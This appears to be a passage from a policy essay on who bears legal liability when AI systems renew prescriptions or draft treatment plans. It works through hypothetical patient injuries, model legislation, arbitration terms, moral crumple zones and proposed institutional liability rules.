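- Legislators in Iowa, Idaho and other states have introduced bills to license AI medical services. Many follow a template from the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favours AI, the Associated Press reports.

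The Cicero Institute's *AI Medical Services Act Model Bill* (2026) would help patients by defining liability and insurance requirements. But it would also require a supermajority vote for any rule that restricts what AI may do. The institute is reasonably worried about doctors blocking competition. However, the requirement would make it harder for a regulator who discovered a danger to restrict the AI than to leave it alone, even though restoring human review ought to be the quicker step.

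### Who answers for a wrong renewal

Suppose Doctronic's pilot has reached phase three, in which no physician checks most renewals. A woman takes apixaban, a blood thinner, and a hospital tells her to stop because she has a bleeding ulcer. She misunderstands and asks for a renewal, and the AI approves another 90 days. She bleeds again and nearly dies.

If the patient's own doctor had made this mistake, responsibility would rest with a named, licensed clinician, whom a board could discipline and whose insurer could pay. Jaiswal and colleagues contrasted this in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in August 2026 with automated renewal, in which responsibility is spread across five parties, according to Nonalgorithmic. The table applies their list of parties to this case.

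| Party | What it could have done | Why it might avoid responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Asked about ulcers, or obtained the hospital's records | Its terms of service limit claims |
| Contracted physician | Found the weakness when reviewing earlier renewals | Never saw this request |
| State | Kept blood thinners out of the pilot | States are often immune from suits over regulatory decisions |
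| Pharmacy | Questioned the renewal | Its records don't show the ulcer |
| Patient | Mentioned the ulcer | Nobody may have asked her about it |

Doctronic had the most control, so her strongest claim is against it. But the researchers report that Doctronic's terms include a denial that the service creates a physician–patient relationship, which a malpractice claim normally requires. The terms also cap damages and require individual arbitration. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce terms like these, but she would have to win that argument before anyone considered her injury. She would also need to show what the AI asked her and what she answered. Doctronic promised the state that it would log every decision, but the agreement doesn't entitle her to a copy of the log.

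*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a summary of Mello's commentary on the pilot, raises the same concern about terms that disclaim liability. Becker's Hospital Review reports that Doctronic does have malpractice insurance that holds the AI to a physician's standard, so there may be money to pay her if she can get her claim heard. The state could make that much easier by requiring Doctronic to drop the limits on patients' claims and give patients their records. It already requires the company to protect state offices against claims arising from the pilot.

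In phase one, she could sue the physician as well as the company, because a physician approves each renewal. The state's promise not to discipline a named prescriber wouldn't prevent that lawsuit, and it doesn't clearly cover a physician who reviewed and approved the request.

### When a clinician signs a wrong draft

Suppose the plan the family doctor signed without reading contained a dangerous dose that injured her patient. This case is much simpler for the patient. The doctor owed him a duty of care, and a court would ask whether a reasonably careful doctor would have approved the plan. Saying that the AI wrote it would be a weak defence, because her job was to check it. If she is an employee, her clinic is normally liable for her negligence too, and an insurer will usually pay.

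The patient could also sue the software's developer, but he would have to show that a defect in the product caused his injury. The developer would reply that it had told clinicians to check every draft. New EU product liability rules may make claims against developers easier, because they explicitly cover software and don't require proof of negligence. They apply to products that go on sale after December 8, 2026.

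Provider groups have asked the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, arguing that the makers are best able to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The provider groups have an obvious interest in this, but they are right about faults inside the model, which no clinic can inspect. Their argument is less convincing when an error gets through because a doctor didn't read what she signed, or because her clinic gave her no time to read it.

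### Does a named reviewer protect patients?

Elish (2019) argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* that people tend to blame the human closest to an automated system's failure, even when that person had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas the human operator, in Elish's account, absorbs the blame and protects the technology.

The family doctor could easily end up in that position. Suppose 2% of the AI's plans are wrong. If her clinic sends her 30 plans a day and she catches 80% of the errors, she will sign about 30 wrong plans in 250 working days. If it sends her 120 a day and her catch rate falls to 20%, she will sign about 480. If she still had time to read them all and catch 80% of the errors, she would sign only about 120. The other 360 result from the clinic's decision about her workload, even though she is the one who signs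 them.

*Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein et al., 2025) found that mock jurors were more likely to side against a radiologist who missed an abnormality if an AI had flagged it than if the AI had missed it too. A doctor who worries about lawsuits therefore has a reason to go along with the AI when she is unsure, so fear of blame may not make her more careful.

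Keeping a named person responsible gives patients someone to hold to account. The case of the woman with the ulcer shows how much harder a claim becomes without one. A clinician who can lose her licence also has a personal reason to read carefully, and she can explain to the patient what happened. Only these last two advantages require an individual reviewer. For compensation, the patient needs a party with a clear duty and enough money, and a hospital or developer can fill that role at least as well as a doctor.

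A fairer rule would let the patient claim compensation from the institution that chose the AI and set the workload, or from the developer when the AI treats patients directly. That party could then recover the money from whoever caused the error. The clinician would be responsible for errors she had the time, information and authority to catch. This would require the hospital to record how many cases it assigned her, how long she had for each and what the software showed her. Without those records, a court may have little evidence beyond her signature.
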